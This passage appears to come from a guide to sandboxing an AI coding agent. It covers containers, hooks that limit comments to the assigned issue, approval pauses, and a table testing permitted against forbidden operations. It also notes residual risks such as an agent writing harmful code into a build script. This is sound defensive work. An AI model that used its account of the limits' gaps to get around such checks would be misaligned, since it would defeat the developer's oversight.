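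**3. Rules for the consequential actions that remain.** The agent may comment only on the assigned issue. In Claude Code, a hook can check the issue number. A comment on the right issue could still include source code, so the harness pauses before posting to let the developer read it. The developer is more likely to read it carefully because each task has only one planned approval.

If the agent needs another package or directory, the developer adds it to the container and doesn't approve a command outside it.

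**4. Test permitted and forbidden operations.** A configuration that blocks everything would pass a test of forbidden operations alone, so each limit needs both kinds of test. The developer can use a dummy file and test issues so that a failed test does no harm:

| Limit | Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Files | edit a source file and build the project | open a dummy file outside the container, using the read tool, the shell and a program that the shell starts |
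| Network | get a reply from the model | contact an unlisted site from the shell |
| Tools | read the assigned issue | close a test issue |
| Arguments | comment on the assigned issue after approval | comment on a test issue |
| Start-up | start a session in the container | start a session when the container isn't available |

Codex can do part of this testing automatically for its command rules. An operator can include in a rule examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. This shows that the rule matches the right commands, but not what those commands do when they run.

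The agent can still damage the clone or write something harmful into the build script. The developer can discard a damaged clone. To guard against a harmful script, the developer should review the changes before merging them, and run the build only in the container until then.

The configuration is also somewhat less convenient, because the agent can't look up documentation online or install a package that the developer didn't anticipate. The developer should repeat the tests after changing a setting or updating the harness, because an update can change the defaults.
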